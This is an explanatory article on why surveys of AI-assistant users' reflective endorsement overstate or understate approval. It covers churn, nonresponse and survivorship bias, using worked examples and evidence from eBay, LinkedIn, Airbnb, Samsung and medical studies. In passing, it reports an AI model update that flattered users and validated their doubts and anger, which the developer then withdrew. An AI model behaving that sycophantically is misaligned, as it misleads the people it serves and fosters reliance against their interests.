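# Who is missing from surveys that ask users whether they endorse their use of an AI assistant

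## What an endorsement survey measures and whom it leaves out

In an endorsement survey, a product's maker asks users to look back and say whether they are satisfied with their use of the product, regret it or approve of it. Companies have run satisfaction surveys for decades, but developers of AI assistants, conversational programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have a further reason to want them. Asking users later may reveal that an assistant pleased them in the moment but left them worse off over a few months, for example by flattering them or by doing work they meant to learn to do themselves.

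An endorsement survey measures only whether the people who answer it endorse their use of the assistant. Someone who gave up the assistant in the second week may never see the question, and most people who do see it ignore it. If 80 percent of respondents are satisfied, whether the same is true of all users depends on why the others left or didn't answer. The problem gets worse when a developer optimizes the product for this figure, because it can rise when discontented users leave or stop answering, without anyone being better off.

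### What the question asks

The same person can be satisfied with an assistant's work, regret relying on it so much, and still endorse some of that use. For example, a student who has an assistant draft her essays may like every draft, wish at the end of term that she had written more of them herself, and still approve, all things considered, of having used it while she was ill.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its model, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest, and that acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities.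 They want Claude to be unlike media built to maximize engagement or attention and more like a trusted friend, to whom people return for the value the friend provides and not out of compulsion.

The phrase "would endorse" is conditional. The passage uses it to set a standard for how Claude should treat the person it is talking to, not to propose a poll. A survey replaces that hypothetical verdict with an actual one, given on a particular day and with little reflection. It also covers fewer people. The standard applies to anyone who relied on Claude, including someone who reflected on that reliance and quit, but she is among the people least likely to be on the developer's survey list.

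*Sora 2*, the post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced an app for making and sharing AI-generated video, sets a standard that comes close to a survey item. Altman wrote that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their lives are better for using Sora than they would have been without it. Otherwise OpenAI would change the app significantly and, if it could not fix the problem, stop offering it. The comparison is hard for a respondent to make because she has to imagine the same six months without the app. It is also unclear whether a person who deleted the app in the first month counts as a user. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a built-in way to poll users periodically on their wellbeing, but a poll inside an app reaches only people who still open it. OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, days before even the first users could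 have looked back on six months. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a narrower focus and scarce computing power, so it is not evidence of how users would have answered.

A developer could instead try to infer approval from behavior. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how long they spend. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return to things they wish they could stop using, and someone has to ask them to tell the two cases apart.

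The timing of a survey also affects who answers it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that. The obvious way is to ask users about their use some time afterward. Waiting longer may make their answers more considered, but it also gives more users time to leave before they are asked.

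### How a score steers a product

Optimizing a product for an endorsement score can mean training on the survey answers, using them to choose between product versions, or having staff adjust the product to improve them.

Google has used survey responses to train part of a recommender system, a program that picks what to show a user next. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, describe a model that learns from these responses to predict how satisfied each user would be with each item. The system ranks items by combining these predictions with those of models that forecast engagement. The counterpart in a language model is a reward signal, a rating of its responses that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its April update had added one such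 signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users give these ratings on the spot and for a single response, so they are far from endorsement on reflection, but a developer could train on later, more considered answers in much the same way.

A company can use survey answers to choose between versions of a model without training on them. OpenAI runs A/B tests, which compare two versions side by side, by giving a candidate model to a small number of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences and usage patterns. Before the April launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on the users' feedback and later called that the wrong decision.

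Tuning by staff is the least formal way to optimize a product for a survey score. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reports that surveys play a major role in product decisions at the professional network LinkedIn, and that the company follows the trend in its scores to calibrate development. Its main measure is the net promoter score. Members rate how likely they are to recommend the product on a scale of 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below. A team that keeps the changes after which the score rose and drops the others is optimizing for it, only more slowly than an algorithm would.

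Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the rating is a simple satisfaction metric, and the company cannot use the responses to train its models. That rule would still allow a product team to compare versions by their ratings.

### Four stages between a user and an answer

To appear in an endorsement score, a person has to pass four stages: she uses the product, stays, is asked, and answers.

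The score is supposed to describe everyone who uses the product. People who never tried it are excluded because they have no use to endorse. The developer still has to decide what counts as use, and the decision matters because people who opened an app once are a different group from people who kept it for a month.

Some people who start using an AI assistant later stop, which the industry calls churn. Attrition is the broader term for any loss of people from a study or user base between its start and the measurement. Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging the whole original group by those who remained.

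A developer can survey only people in its sampling frame, the list from which it draws its sample. LinkedIn builds the frame for its general email survey from members active in the past 180 days. Its surveys inside the product reach only people who use the product while the survey is running. In one comparison of two mobile apps, LinkedIn wanted to know about everyone active over six months but sampled for only 30 days, so frequent users were more likely to be included. People can also leave the frame while still using the product, since some developers let them opt out, as Anthropic does with the session survey in Claude Code.

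Finally, users who are asked to take a survey usually don't answer it, which is called nonresponse. Users answered roughly 2 percent of the surveys in Christakopoulou and colleagues' data and about 0.6 percent of those in LinkedIn's app study.

The chances at these stages multiply. Someone with a 90 percent chance of staying, a 100 percent chance of then getting the question, and a 10 percent chance of then replying has a 9 percent chance of appearing in the results. That overall probability is her response propensity.

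### An example with invented figures

Suppose 1,000 people use version A of an assistant, and 600 of them would endorse their use if they thought about it, while 400 would not. Of the endorsers, 90 percent keep using it, compared with 70 percent of the non-endorsers. The developer asks everyone who stayed whether they endorse their use, and 10 percent of the remaining endorsers and 5 percent of the remaining non-endorsers answer. Everyone who answers is truthful, and leaving doesn't change anyone's mind.

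Version B is slightly worse. Only 550 of its 1,000 users endorse their use. Endorsers stay at the same rate as before, but only 30 percent of the other 450 stay. Response rates do not change. All these figures are invented, and the fractions of a person in the table are averages over many repetitions.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse / do not endorse | 600 / 400 | 550 / 450 |
| Of these, stay | 540 / 280 | 495 / 135 |
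| Of these, answer | 54 / 14 | 49.5 / 6.75 |
| Endorsement among all users | 60% | 55% |
| Endorsement among those who stay | 65.9% | 78.6% |
| Endorsement in the survey | 79.4% | 88.0% |

A developer who picks the version with the higher score picks B, which the survey puts 8.6 points ahead although it is actually 5 points behind. If version B had kept and lost people at version A's rates, its survey would have shown 75.9 percent, a fall of about 3.5 points, which is at least in the right direction. The departure of discontented users raises that figure by 12.1 points. This increase is a composition effect, the part of a change in an average that comes from who is counted rather than from a change in anyone's experience. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone randomly assigned to each version, including those who left, would show the true fall if all of them answered.

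Under version A, there are 1.5 endorsers for every non-endorser. An endorser's probability of responding is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and a non-endorser's is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percent, so an endorser is about 2.6 times as likely to appear in the results. Multiplying 1.5 by that ratio gives odds of about 3.9 to 1 among respondents, which means 79.4 percent of them are endorsers. Under version B, the ratio of response probabilities is 6.

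Ratios of this size would make a test like Altman's easy to pass. At version A's rates of staying and answering, a survey shows a majority in favor once just over 28 percent of users endorse their use, and at version B's rates the threshold is just over 14 percent.

### The size of the error

A formula associated with the Dutch survey statistician Jelke Bethlehem gives the gap for any pattern of staying and answering:

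respondents' mean − population mean = covariance of response propensity and endorsement ÷ mean response propensity

The covariance measures how far endorsement and the chance of answering rise and fall together across users. It is positive if people who endorse their use are more likely to end up answering, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two have no linear relation.

Let y be a user's endorsement (1 for yes, 0 for no) and ρ her response propensity. The expected number of answers is the sum of ρ over all users, and the expected number of favorable answers is the sum of ρy. The respondents' expected mean is therefore the average of ρy divided by the average of ρ, apart from a small discrepancy that vanishes in large samples. Subtracting the average of y gives a fraction with the average of ρ as its denominator. Its numerator is the average of ρy minus the product of the averages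 of ρ and y, which is the covariance of ρ and y.

With a yes-or-no answer and one propensity for each camp, the covariance equals the share of endorsers times the share of non-endorsers times the difference between their propensities. For version A:

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.09 − 0.035) = 0.0132

The mean propensity is 0.068 (68 answers from 1,000 users), and 0.0132 / 0.068 = 0.194. Adding this gap of 19.4 points to the true 60 percent gives the survey's 79.4 percent. The same calculation for version B gives a gap of 33 points.

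The formula does not include the number of users, so adding users does not shrink the gap. With only 68 answers, version A's score has a margin of chance error of nearly 10 points either way. With a million users and 68,000 answers, that margin shrinks to about 0.3 points, but the gap remains. A low response rate does not in itself widen the gap either. If every user became half as likely to answer, the covariance and the mean propensity would both halve, leaving the gap unchanged. The gap depends on how unequal the propensities are relative to their average, and on whether contented and discontented users differ in how likely they are to answer.

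Nonresponse bias can make a survey's average score too high or too low. In Google's data, the response rate rose with the satisfaction score, which inflates the average. Duan and colleagues warn that people who dislike a redesign are more likely to answer a survey about it, and that the score will be too low if they outnumber people who like the redesign among the extra respondents.

LinkedIn's researchers use a simpler formula. The population mean minus the respondents' mean equals the nonrespondents' mean minus the respondents' mean, multiplied by the share of people who do not respond. In version A, 932 people give no answer, counting the 180 who left, and 546 of them, or 58.6 percent, endorse their use. The formula gives 0.932 × (58.6 − 79.4), or −19.4 points, which is the same gap with the sign reversed because the subtraction runs the other way. Both this formula and the covariance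 version require knowing what nonrespondents think, but the covariance version breaks the gap down into each user's chances of staying, being asked and answering, which a change in the product can alter.

### Two kinds of missing answer

Whether an analyst can correct for missing answers depends on why they are missing. The standard terms come from the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Answers are missing at random if their absence depends only on things the analyst has recorded, and missing not at random if it still depends on the answer itself after accounting for those things. The first term is misleading, because answers can be missing at random even when some groups respond far more often than others, as long as the analyst knows who belongs to which group.

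In LinkedIn's American data, members who were actively looking for a job answered the app survey at a rate of 0.96 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for other members, and the job-seekers' net promoter score was 22.1 points higher. A raw average therefore overstates how well members as a whole think of the app. LinkedIn knows which members are looking for jobs, so it can weight each group to its proper share of the membership. This corrects the average if pleased and displeased members within each group are equally likely to answer, in which case the answers are missing at random. If pleased job-seekers answer more readily than displeased ones, the answers are missing not at random, and an error remains after weighting.

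The 1,000-user example is a harder case because whether users stay and answer depends on endorsement itself, and the developer has recorded nothing that separates users who endorse their use from those who don't. Christakopoulou and colleagues also classify their survey data as missing not at random, because whatever shapes a user's liking for an item affects both her rating and her decision to give one. But their correction estimates each user's chance of responding from recorded features, such as her recent activity and the item's topic, so it can remove the bias only to the extent that those features capture those shared causes.

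A developer cannot tell from the answers it has which kind it is facing. Version A's developer can see that 1,000 people started, 820 stayed and 68 answered, 54 of them favorably. Another product could have 794 endorsers among its 1,000 users, with staying and answering unrelated to endorsement. If 82 percent of endorsers and non-endorsers alike stayed, and 8.3 percent of those answered, its developer would expect to see the same counts, even though only 60 percent of Version A's users endorse theirs. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own adjusted scores, because they do not know how much bias is left and could hardly find out without reaching the nonrespondents some other way.

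## Users who leave before they are asked

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy customer can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain to the firm, which he called voice. He pointed out that the customers who care most about quality, and who would make the most useful complaints, are often the first to leave. An endorsement survey collects voice, usually only from people who have not yet exited.

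A developer can tell from an inactive account that a user has left, but not why. A user who quit in disgust and one who finished her project look the same in the logs, and neither is likely to open the app on the day the survey appears.

### Silence on eBay

The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied silent departures on eBay, where buyers can rate a seller after each purchase. eBay's feedback score was the number of positive ratings divided by the number of positive and negative ratings, so unrated purchases did not count. Nosko and Tadelis found that buyers were less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience, and that many left eBay instead. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes this in Hirschman's terms, saying that eBay wanted people to use their voice but its system pushed them toward exit, some more than others.

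Nosko and Tadelis give the example of two sellers, each with 99 positive ratings and one negative, so both score 99 percent. But seller A made 120 sales and seller B made 150, so 20 of A's buyers and 50 of B's left no rating. If silence often follows a bad purchase, B is probably the worse seller. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided positive ratings by all sales, which gives A 82.5 percent and B 66 percent. This measure predicted the quality of buyers' experiences better than the feedback score did. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, cite the finding as a reason it is hard to work out buyers' average experience from ratings.

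The same method works on the two invented assistants above. Version A gets 54 favorable answers from the 1,000 people who started using it, and version B gets 49.5. This count correctly ranks A ahead, although B's ordinary survey score is 8.6 points higher. A's figure of 5.4 percent is useless as an estimate of how many users endorse their use, which is 60 percent. The ranking is right only because endorsers stay and answer at the same rates under both versions. A developer who sent contented users more reminders would raise this figure too.

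### The cost of waiting for a considered answer

Developers use these surveys to learn what users think on reflection, but reflection also leads some users to quit, often before they are asked. A student may decide in November that she should be writing her own essays and cancel her subscription that week. A survey sent in December goes to the students who never came to that conclusion, or who did and kept using the assistant. Thumbs-down ratings have less of this problem because users give them within seconds of a response, before they have had much chance to leave over it.

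To see how quickly this can distort a score, suppose version A's retention rates apply every month, so that 90 percent of the remaining endorsers and 70 percent of the remaining non-endorsers are still using it a month later. As before, leaving does not change whether a user endorses their use.

| Months before the survey | Endorsers remaining | Non-endorsers remaining | Endorsement among those remaining |
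|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 1 | 540 | 280 | 65.9% |
| 3 | 437 | 137 | 76.1% |
| 6 | 319 | 47 | 87.1% |
| 12 | 169 | 6 | 96.8% |

The ratio of endorsers to non-endorsers grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, each month. After a year, the developer would find almost universal approval among the 175 remaining users, even if every one of them answered.

Asking immediately can also overstate approval, because some users have not yet noticed problems. Suppose that on the first day half of the 400 eventual non-endorsers have not noticed anything wrong and would say they approve. A survey that day would show 80 percent approval. By the third month everyone has decided, and a survey of the remaining users shows 76.1 percent, which is closer to the truth. By the sixth month it shows 87.1 percent, which is less accurate than the first-day result. The best time to ask depends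 on how fast people form a settled judgment and how fast endorsers and non-endorsers leave. The developer sees only how many people leave in total, so it cannot work out the best time from its usage data.

A constant monthly rate probably exaggerates the later losses in the table, since losses often slow down. *Loss to follow-up after total hip replacement*, by Imam, Barke and colleagues, reports that 99 percent of patients at their center completed a questionnaire about their condition before surgery, 90.6 percent six weeks after it, 89 percent at six months, 83 percent at one year and 79 percent at two years. The share fell 8.4 percentage points by six weeks, but only another 1.6 points by six months. If an assistant's users left in the same pattern, a developer that had already waited six weeks would lose few more by waiting until six months. But users can drop an app at any time, unlike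 patients with a new hip, so a developer should plot its own curve before choosing a survey date.

### Loss to follow-up in medicine

Medical researchers call these people "lost to follow-up". Surgeons judge an artificial joint by how long it lasts. The standard calculation assumes that patients who stop attending check-ups are as likely to have a failed joint as those who continue. Murray and colleagues (1997), in *Loss to follow-up matters*, tested that assumption on 2,268 people with hip replacements, 142 of whom disappeared from the records during 16 years of follow-up.

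Murray and colleagues compared the 142 patients who stopped attending with a matched group who continued. At their last visit, those who stopped had worse pain, a smaller range of movement, worse X-rays and a lower opinion of their own progress. Murray and colleagues concluded that a calculation that ignores such patients will probably make the operation look better than it is.

The comparison uses each patient's last visit because the researchers did not trace the 142 patients afterward. Some may have recovered, and others may have had the hip replaced elsewhere. The comparison is still better than guessing, and a developer could easily copy it by matching each user who left with a similar user who stayed and comparing their last ratings. It would miss users who left without rating anything, and the eBay evidence suggests they may be the unhappiest.

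The 142 patients were only 6 percent of the total, but the cumulative loss at 15 years, an estimate of the share of patients who would be gone after a full 15 years, was 20 percent. The figures differ because many patients had joined the study recently and had had little time to drop out. Murray and colleagues recommend quoting the cumulative rate because the overall percentage hides the size of the problem. Similarly, if most accounts in a fast-growing product are a few weeks old, the share of all accounts that are inactive can look small even when few of last year's users remain.

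They also propose a simple check on a study's reliability: divide the number of patients lost by the number of known failures. The result should ideally be below 1. At 1, if every lost patient's hip had failed, the true number of failures would be twice the number recorded. Version A's survey found 14 people who do not endorse their use and got no answer from 932, so the equivalent figure is about 67. By the surgeons' standard, the survey provides almost no information about how many users are dissatisfied.

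### Light users and former users

Even if nobody ever left, a survey inside a product would reach frequent users more easily than occasional ones. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 heavy users, who visit every day, and 100 light users, who each have a 50 percent chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day experiment would include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users would make up about two thirds of the sample even though they are half of the population.

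Now suppose 80 percent of the heavy users and 40 percent of the light users endorse their use of the site. The true figure is 60 percent, but a one-day survey that everyone answered would show 66.7 percent.

A longer survey misses fewer people. Someone who visits on a share *p* of days has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of appearing at least once in *k* days. For the light users in the example, that is 50 percent after one day, 75 percent after two and more than 99 percent after a week, when the imbalance has almost disappeared. Real products also have people who visit once a month or less, who take much longer to appear. If users' daily chances of visiting were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who never appeared in *k* days would be 1 / (*k* + 1), which is 6.7 percent in two weeks and 3.4 percent in four. Wang and colleagues show that under fairly mild conditions heavy-user bias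 shrinks at about this rate, so doubling the length of an experiment only halves the bias.

Because the decline is regular, they can extrapolate from it. If *h*(*k*) is the result after *k* days, then *k* × *h*(*k*) − (*k* − 1) × *h*(*k* − 1) removes the part of the bias that shrinks as 1 / *k*. To make the estimate steadier, they leave out each day in turn and average the results. In a simulated 14-day experiment with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was 0.022 too high on average and the corrected one was 0.002 too low.

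Wang and colleagues' model assumes that each user's chance of visiting stays the same from day to day, and that the version she is given does not change how often she visits. They say that in their experience most experiments meet the second condition, and they advise checking it by comparing the average number of active days in the two groups. Churn violates both conditions. If the developer waits long enough, a light user will appear but someone who has quit will not, and waiting gives more people time to quit.

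LinkedIn replaced its mobile app in November 2015 and wanted to know whether members preferred the new one. It surveyed users of the old app before the launch and users of the new app afterward. A year after the launch, about 5 percent of users were still on the old app. They used LinkedIn differently from the people who had switched and gave different scores, but the survey in the new app could not reach them. Duan and colleagues therefore defined the population for both surveys as everyone who had used the mobile app in the previous six months, whether or not they had adopted the new version.

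One company showed each member a survey link at most once and, even with a response rate of about 0.6 percent, collected 2,000 to 4,000 answers in each country studied. Weighting the answers by members' activity and by whether they were looking for a job lowered the net promoter score by 10.9 points in Germany, 6.5 in the United States and 0.6 in India. The members who were easiest to reach were therefore more favorable, but the size of the error varied widely between countries, even though the company and the question were the same.

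A six-month window also determines when former users drop out of the population. LinkedIn's population excludes someone who gave up the app seven months before the survey. It includes someone who gave it up four months before, but she could not see the survey, so similar members who are still active have to represent her. They represent her poorly if she left because she disliked the app.

### Engagement and answering in a planning app

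Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, could compare people who answered a later survey with people who did not, because they had logs for both. They recruited 1,932 new users of Structured, a daily planner for phones, logged their app use for six weeks, and then asked how satisfied they were with the progress the app had brought them. The survey is close to an endorsement survey in its timing and question, although Structured is not an AI assistant.

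The researchers sorted users into three profiles by how many tasks they created, how many they completed, how often they set up recurring tasks, and how many days they were active. Among highly engaged users, 15 of 101 completed the final survey, or 14.9 percent. Among "passive" users, who set up recurring tasks but opened the app only now and then, 48 of 628 did, or 7.6 percent. Among "low engagement" users, who created few tasks and left most of them unfinished, 9 of 175 did, or 5.1 percent. When the researchers put all four measures into one statistical model, only the number of active days predicted who would answer. Each extra day raised the odds by about 5 percent, a result that barely reaches statistical significance.

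Highly engaged users were the most satisfied, rating their progress on a seven-point scale 1.58 points higher than low-engagement users did and 1.18 points higher than passive users did. They made up 11 percent of users but 21 percent of respondents, which raised average satisfaction slightly. Weighting the three profiles by their true shares would lower the average by about 0.14 points, assuming respondents are typical of their profiles.

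That proviso is hard to defend when nine people represent 175. If low-engagement users who disliked the app deleted it and those who liked it stayed to answer, weighting by profile would not reveal the difference. The completion rates do not distinguish people who had deleted the app from people who kept it and ignored the survey. Just over half of the original recruits never produced a usable task record, so the three profiles exclude the people who lost interest fastest. Halder and colleagues treat the satisfaction results as exploratory for reasons like these. They add that they cannot tell whether using the app more made people more satisfied or satisfied people used it more.

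### Contented leavers and unhappy stayers

The missing people can easily be more satisfied than those who remain, unlike most of the missing people discussed so far. Someone who used an assistant to prepare for a statistics exam may pass it, like the assistant and never open it again. If satisfied users leave faster than dissatisfied ones, the survey score will be too low. Swapping version A's rates, so that 70 percent of endorsers and 90 percent of non-endorsers stay, leaves 420 endorsers and 360 non-endorsers. Endorsement among them is 53.8 percent, about 6 points below the true rate.

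Medical studies have the same problem. *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part I* warns that patients who vanish from a study may have died, may have done badly and consulted someone else, or may be doing so well that they saw no point in coming back. In *Outcome in patients lost to follow-up*, a 2003 study of artificial knees, patients who had stopped attending check-ups had fewer failures leading to repeat surgery and more satisfactory results than patients who completed them. Murray and colleagues had found the reverse in hip replacements. Since the direction of the error can differ between two similar operations with similar check-ups, a developer has little basis for assuming that it will be the same for its own product as for someone else's.

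Unhappy users also have reasons to stay. Their employer may have chosen the assistant and built its procedures around it. They may have years of saved conversations that are hard to move, or they may open the app out of habit and wish they didn't. These users remain in the sampling frame, and a survey that reaches them can record their regret. If they are at least as likely to stay as contented users, churn does not inflate the score. A developer therefore cannot infer from low churn that its users are happy, or from high churn that its survey overstates endorsement.

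Dependence is perhaps most plausible with companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who initially used the chatbots more intensively were more likely to still be using them at the second survey, with nearly twice the odds for each standard deviation of intensity. Continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being. These findings are consistent with unhappy users staying, but they don't establish it, because the associations are small, the study was not an experiment, and a lonely person may wholeheartedly endorse her use of a chatbot that keeps her company.

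Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, rather than through Character.AI, so they could reach people who had given up the product. Of the 439 who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped, though the paper describes them in one place as having quit Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. A survey inside the app would have missed them. Even this sample leaves out the people who left fastest, because participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters.

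Participants were recruited through Prolific, and nearly 60 percent of them were no longer active there by the second survey. The researchers could still contact about 480, and roughly nine in ten of those came back. So most of the loss came from people leaving Prolific, which may have had nothing to do with what they thought of Character.AI.

Participants did not return at random, however. People who had completed more tasks on Prolific were more likely to return. People who had used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to return, with the odds falling by a little over a third for each standard deviation of intensity. Those who returned had also reported lower well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences with Heckman's correction, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from causes they did not observe.

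A survey inside Character.AI would therefore have contained too many heavy users, since they were the most likely to stay, while the survey on Prolific contained too few. Either sample could raise or lower an endorsement score, depending on whether heavy users approve of their use more or less than people who quit. The researchers asked the 108 people who had stopped about their well-being but not whether they were glad to have used the chatbots, so the direction of the bias is still unknown for Character.AI.

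## Who answers among those who are asked

Answering a survey takes a minute or two and mainly benefits the company and other users. So the few people who answer usually have a particular reason to, often related to how well the product has worked for them.

Users with strong feelings about an assistant, good or bad, are more likely to answer. Someone whose assistant has just rescued her thesis or ruined a day's work has something to tell the developer, while someone who finds it fairly useful does not. Goodwill also affects who answers, but it brings in only pleased users. A person who likes a product may fill in a survey as a favor to its makers, and a person who has gone off it may feel she owes them nothing.

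People are also more likely to answer if they think something will come of it. Airbnb changed its rules so that hosts and guests could not see each other's reviews until both had written one or 14 days had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that more people wrote reviews after the change, because they were curious about what the other party had written or wanted their own review to be seen. Ratings fell, because people had less chance to return a favor or retaliate. Users of an AI assistant have no host or guest to review them, but they may still answer because they hope the developer will fix a problem, or stay silent because the developer ignored their last complaint.

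Even spare time can be related to satisfaction. Someone who relies on an assistant to get through a busy working day may value it highly but have no time for a survey. Because these influences can make satisfied users either more or less likely to answer, a developer cannot tell by reasoning alone whether the users who don't answer are happier than those who do.

### Silent customers at Samsung

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to infer what customers who gave no rating thought from what they had typed in their support chats. They studied a year of conversations between Samsung's customers and its human support agents, about 167,000 after removing the shortest. Agents typically ended by thanking the customer and asking her to rate her satisfaction with the chat from one to five stars.

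Customers rated 16.2 percent of the conversations. Of those ratings, 45 percent were five stars and 14 percent were one star. The average was 3.79 stars. Counting three stars as neutral, 79.7 percent were neutral or positive. Customers could not see one another's ratings, so they could not copy earlier ones, as people may do on a public review site.

Park and colleagues developed a neural network on 80 percent of 27,057 rated conversations and tested it on the rest. The network used the words and the pauses between messages to predict whether a customer would give one or two stars, which the researchers counted as dissatisfied. When they ran it on the unrated conversations, it classified 54.5 percent of those customers as dissatisfied. By this estimate, only 45.5 percent of customers who left no rating were neutral or positive, 34 percentage points fewer than among those who left one.

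This is weak evidence, because it depends on silent customers' words meaning the same thing as raters' words. The network was trained only on conversations that ended in a rating. If satisfied customers who leave ratings also tend to chat and say thank you, the network may misclassify a customer who gets her answer and closes the window without a word as one who gave up in anger. A modern language model would probably interpret the conversations better than a network from 2018, but it would still have no ratings from silent customers to learn from.

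The result depends heavily on this assumption. The network flagged 82.5 percent of dissatisfied raters, and its published accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the other raters. At those error rates, it would have flagged about 33 percent of silent customers if they had been as satisfied as raters, well short of the reported 54.5 percent. If the same error rates held for silent customers, about 55 percent of them were dissatisfied, almost exactly the reported figure. But if the network wrongly flagged 47 percent of contented silent customers instead of 20 percent, it would have produced the same 54.5 percent with no difference in satisfaction between the two groups. Measuring that error rate would require knowing what some of the silent customers thought.

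Park and colleagues asked three people with experience of the ratings to read 100 unrated conversations and judge whether each customer was dissatisfied. The readers' majority verdicts agreed only modestly with the network's, scoring 0.296 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even closer agreement would not have shown that the predictions were right, because the readers were also guessing from the text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully validate the predictions. Their conclusion that silent customers were less satisfied is plausible, but the figure of 45.5 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many were content.

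### Moderate opinions

Samsung's ratings were concentrated at the top of the scale, with a smaller cluster at the bottom. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found a similar pattern on most platforms. Its strength varied across platforms with how selective customers were about what they reviewed.

The usual explanation is that people with extreme experiences are keener to share them. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, propose another, which is that people with moderate experiences forget to write a review, or let it slip down their list of things to do, sooner than others. In their model, each customer who has not yet written a review does so on a given day with probability *r*. If she doesn't, she drops out of the pool of potential reviewers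 with probability *φ*. The expected share of customers who ever write a review is:

*r* / (1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *φ*))

As an invented example, suppose everyone still in the pool has a 1 percent chance of writing a review each day, while the daily chance of dropping out is 5 percent after an extreme experience and 10 percent after a moderate one. The formula gives review rates of 16.8 percent for extreme experiences and 9.2 percent for moderate ones. People with extreme experiences are nearly twice as likely to write a review, even though everyone who still remembers their experience is equally likely to write on any given day.

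If forgetting is the cause, a reminder should bring back more moderate reviewers than extreme ones. Brandes and colleagues tested this with a large European travel website, using 189,842 hotel bookings, of which 18.6 percent led to a review. The website randomly assigned customers to get their first email asking for a review one, two, five or nine days after their trip. On the first day, 55 percent of the reviews from customers who had been sent the email were extreme (a score of 1, 2, 3 or 6 on a six-point scale), compared with 61 percent of those from customers still waiting for it. Brandes and colleagues chose this definition to make the share of extreme reviews comparable with earlier studies, and two other definitions gave similar results.

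The 2019 draft argues that keenness alone would have made reviews more extreme after the email. The published version, *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2021), no longer rules out keenness as an explanation for the fall in extremity. The keenest customers may already have written their reviews by the time a reminder arrives, leaving mostly moderate ones to respond. Further analysis found evidence for both causes.

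The email reduced the share of very good reviews as well as the share of bad ones, so in most comparisons the average rating hardly moved. A developer that watched only its average rating could miss a large change in who was answering. The change would matter more for a yes-or-no question about endorsement, because users with mild opinions would have to choose yes or no. When these users don't answer, the score is too low if most of them would say yes and too high if most would say no.

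### Paying for missing reviews

Researchers can learn more about people who don't respond by getting some of them to answer. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyzes an experiment that Airbnb ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on 654,868 listings with no reviews. If a guest had not written a review within about eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb emailed a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review.

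The coupon raised the review rate from 24.2 to 37.1 percent and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The fall looks tiny, but the second average includes many guests who would have written a review without being paid. If the coupon did not change what those guests wrote, the extra reviews had an average of about 4.28 stars. The published figures also show what kind of reviews they were:

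| Rating | Reviews without the coupon | Extra reviews due to the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 63% | 49% |
| 3 or 4 stars | 34% | 47% |
| 1 or 2 stars | 4% | 4% |

The coupon therefore brought in mostly guests who were satisfied or had mild reservations, and hardly changed the share of very bad reviews. An earlier draft, *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021), also concludes that the coupon drew in relatively more people with mediocre stays. This fits the results of the travel website's reminders. The new reviewers do not seem to have been harsher judges, since reviewers in the two groups had given five stars at similar rates on earlier trips.

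But 63 percent of the guests who were offered the coupon still wrote nothing. They were more likely to have complained to Airbnb about the stay than the guests who did write, so the unhappiest guests were probably still underrepresented. The experiment also left out everyone who had written a review in the first week or so. Its results therefore describe people who are slow to answer but can be persuaded for $25, and these people may be quite different from those who never answer.

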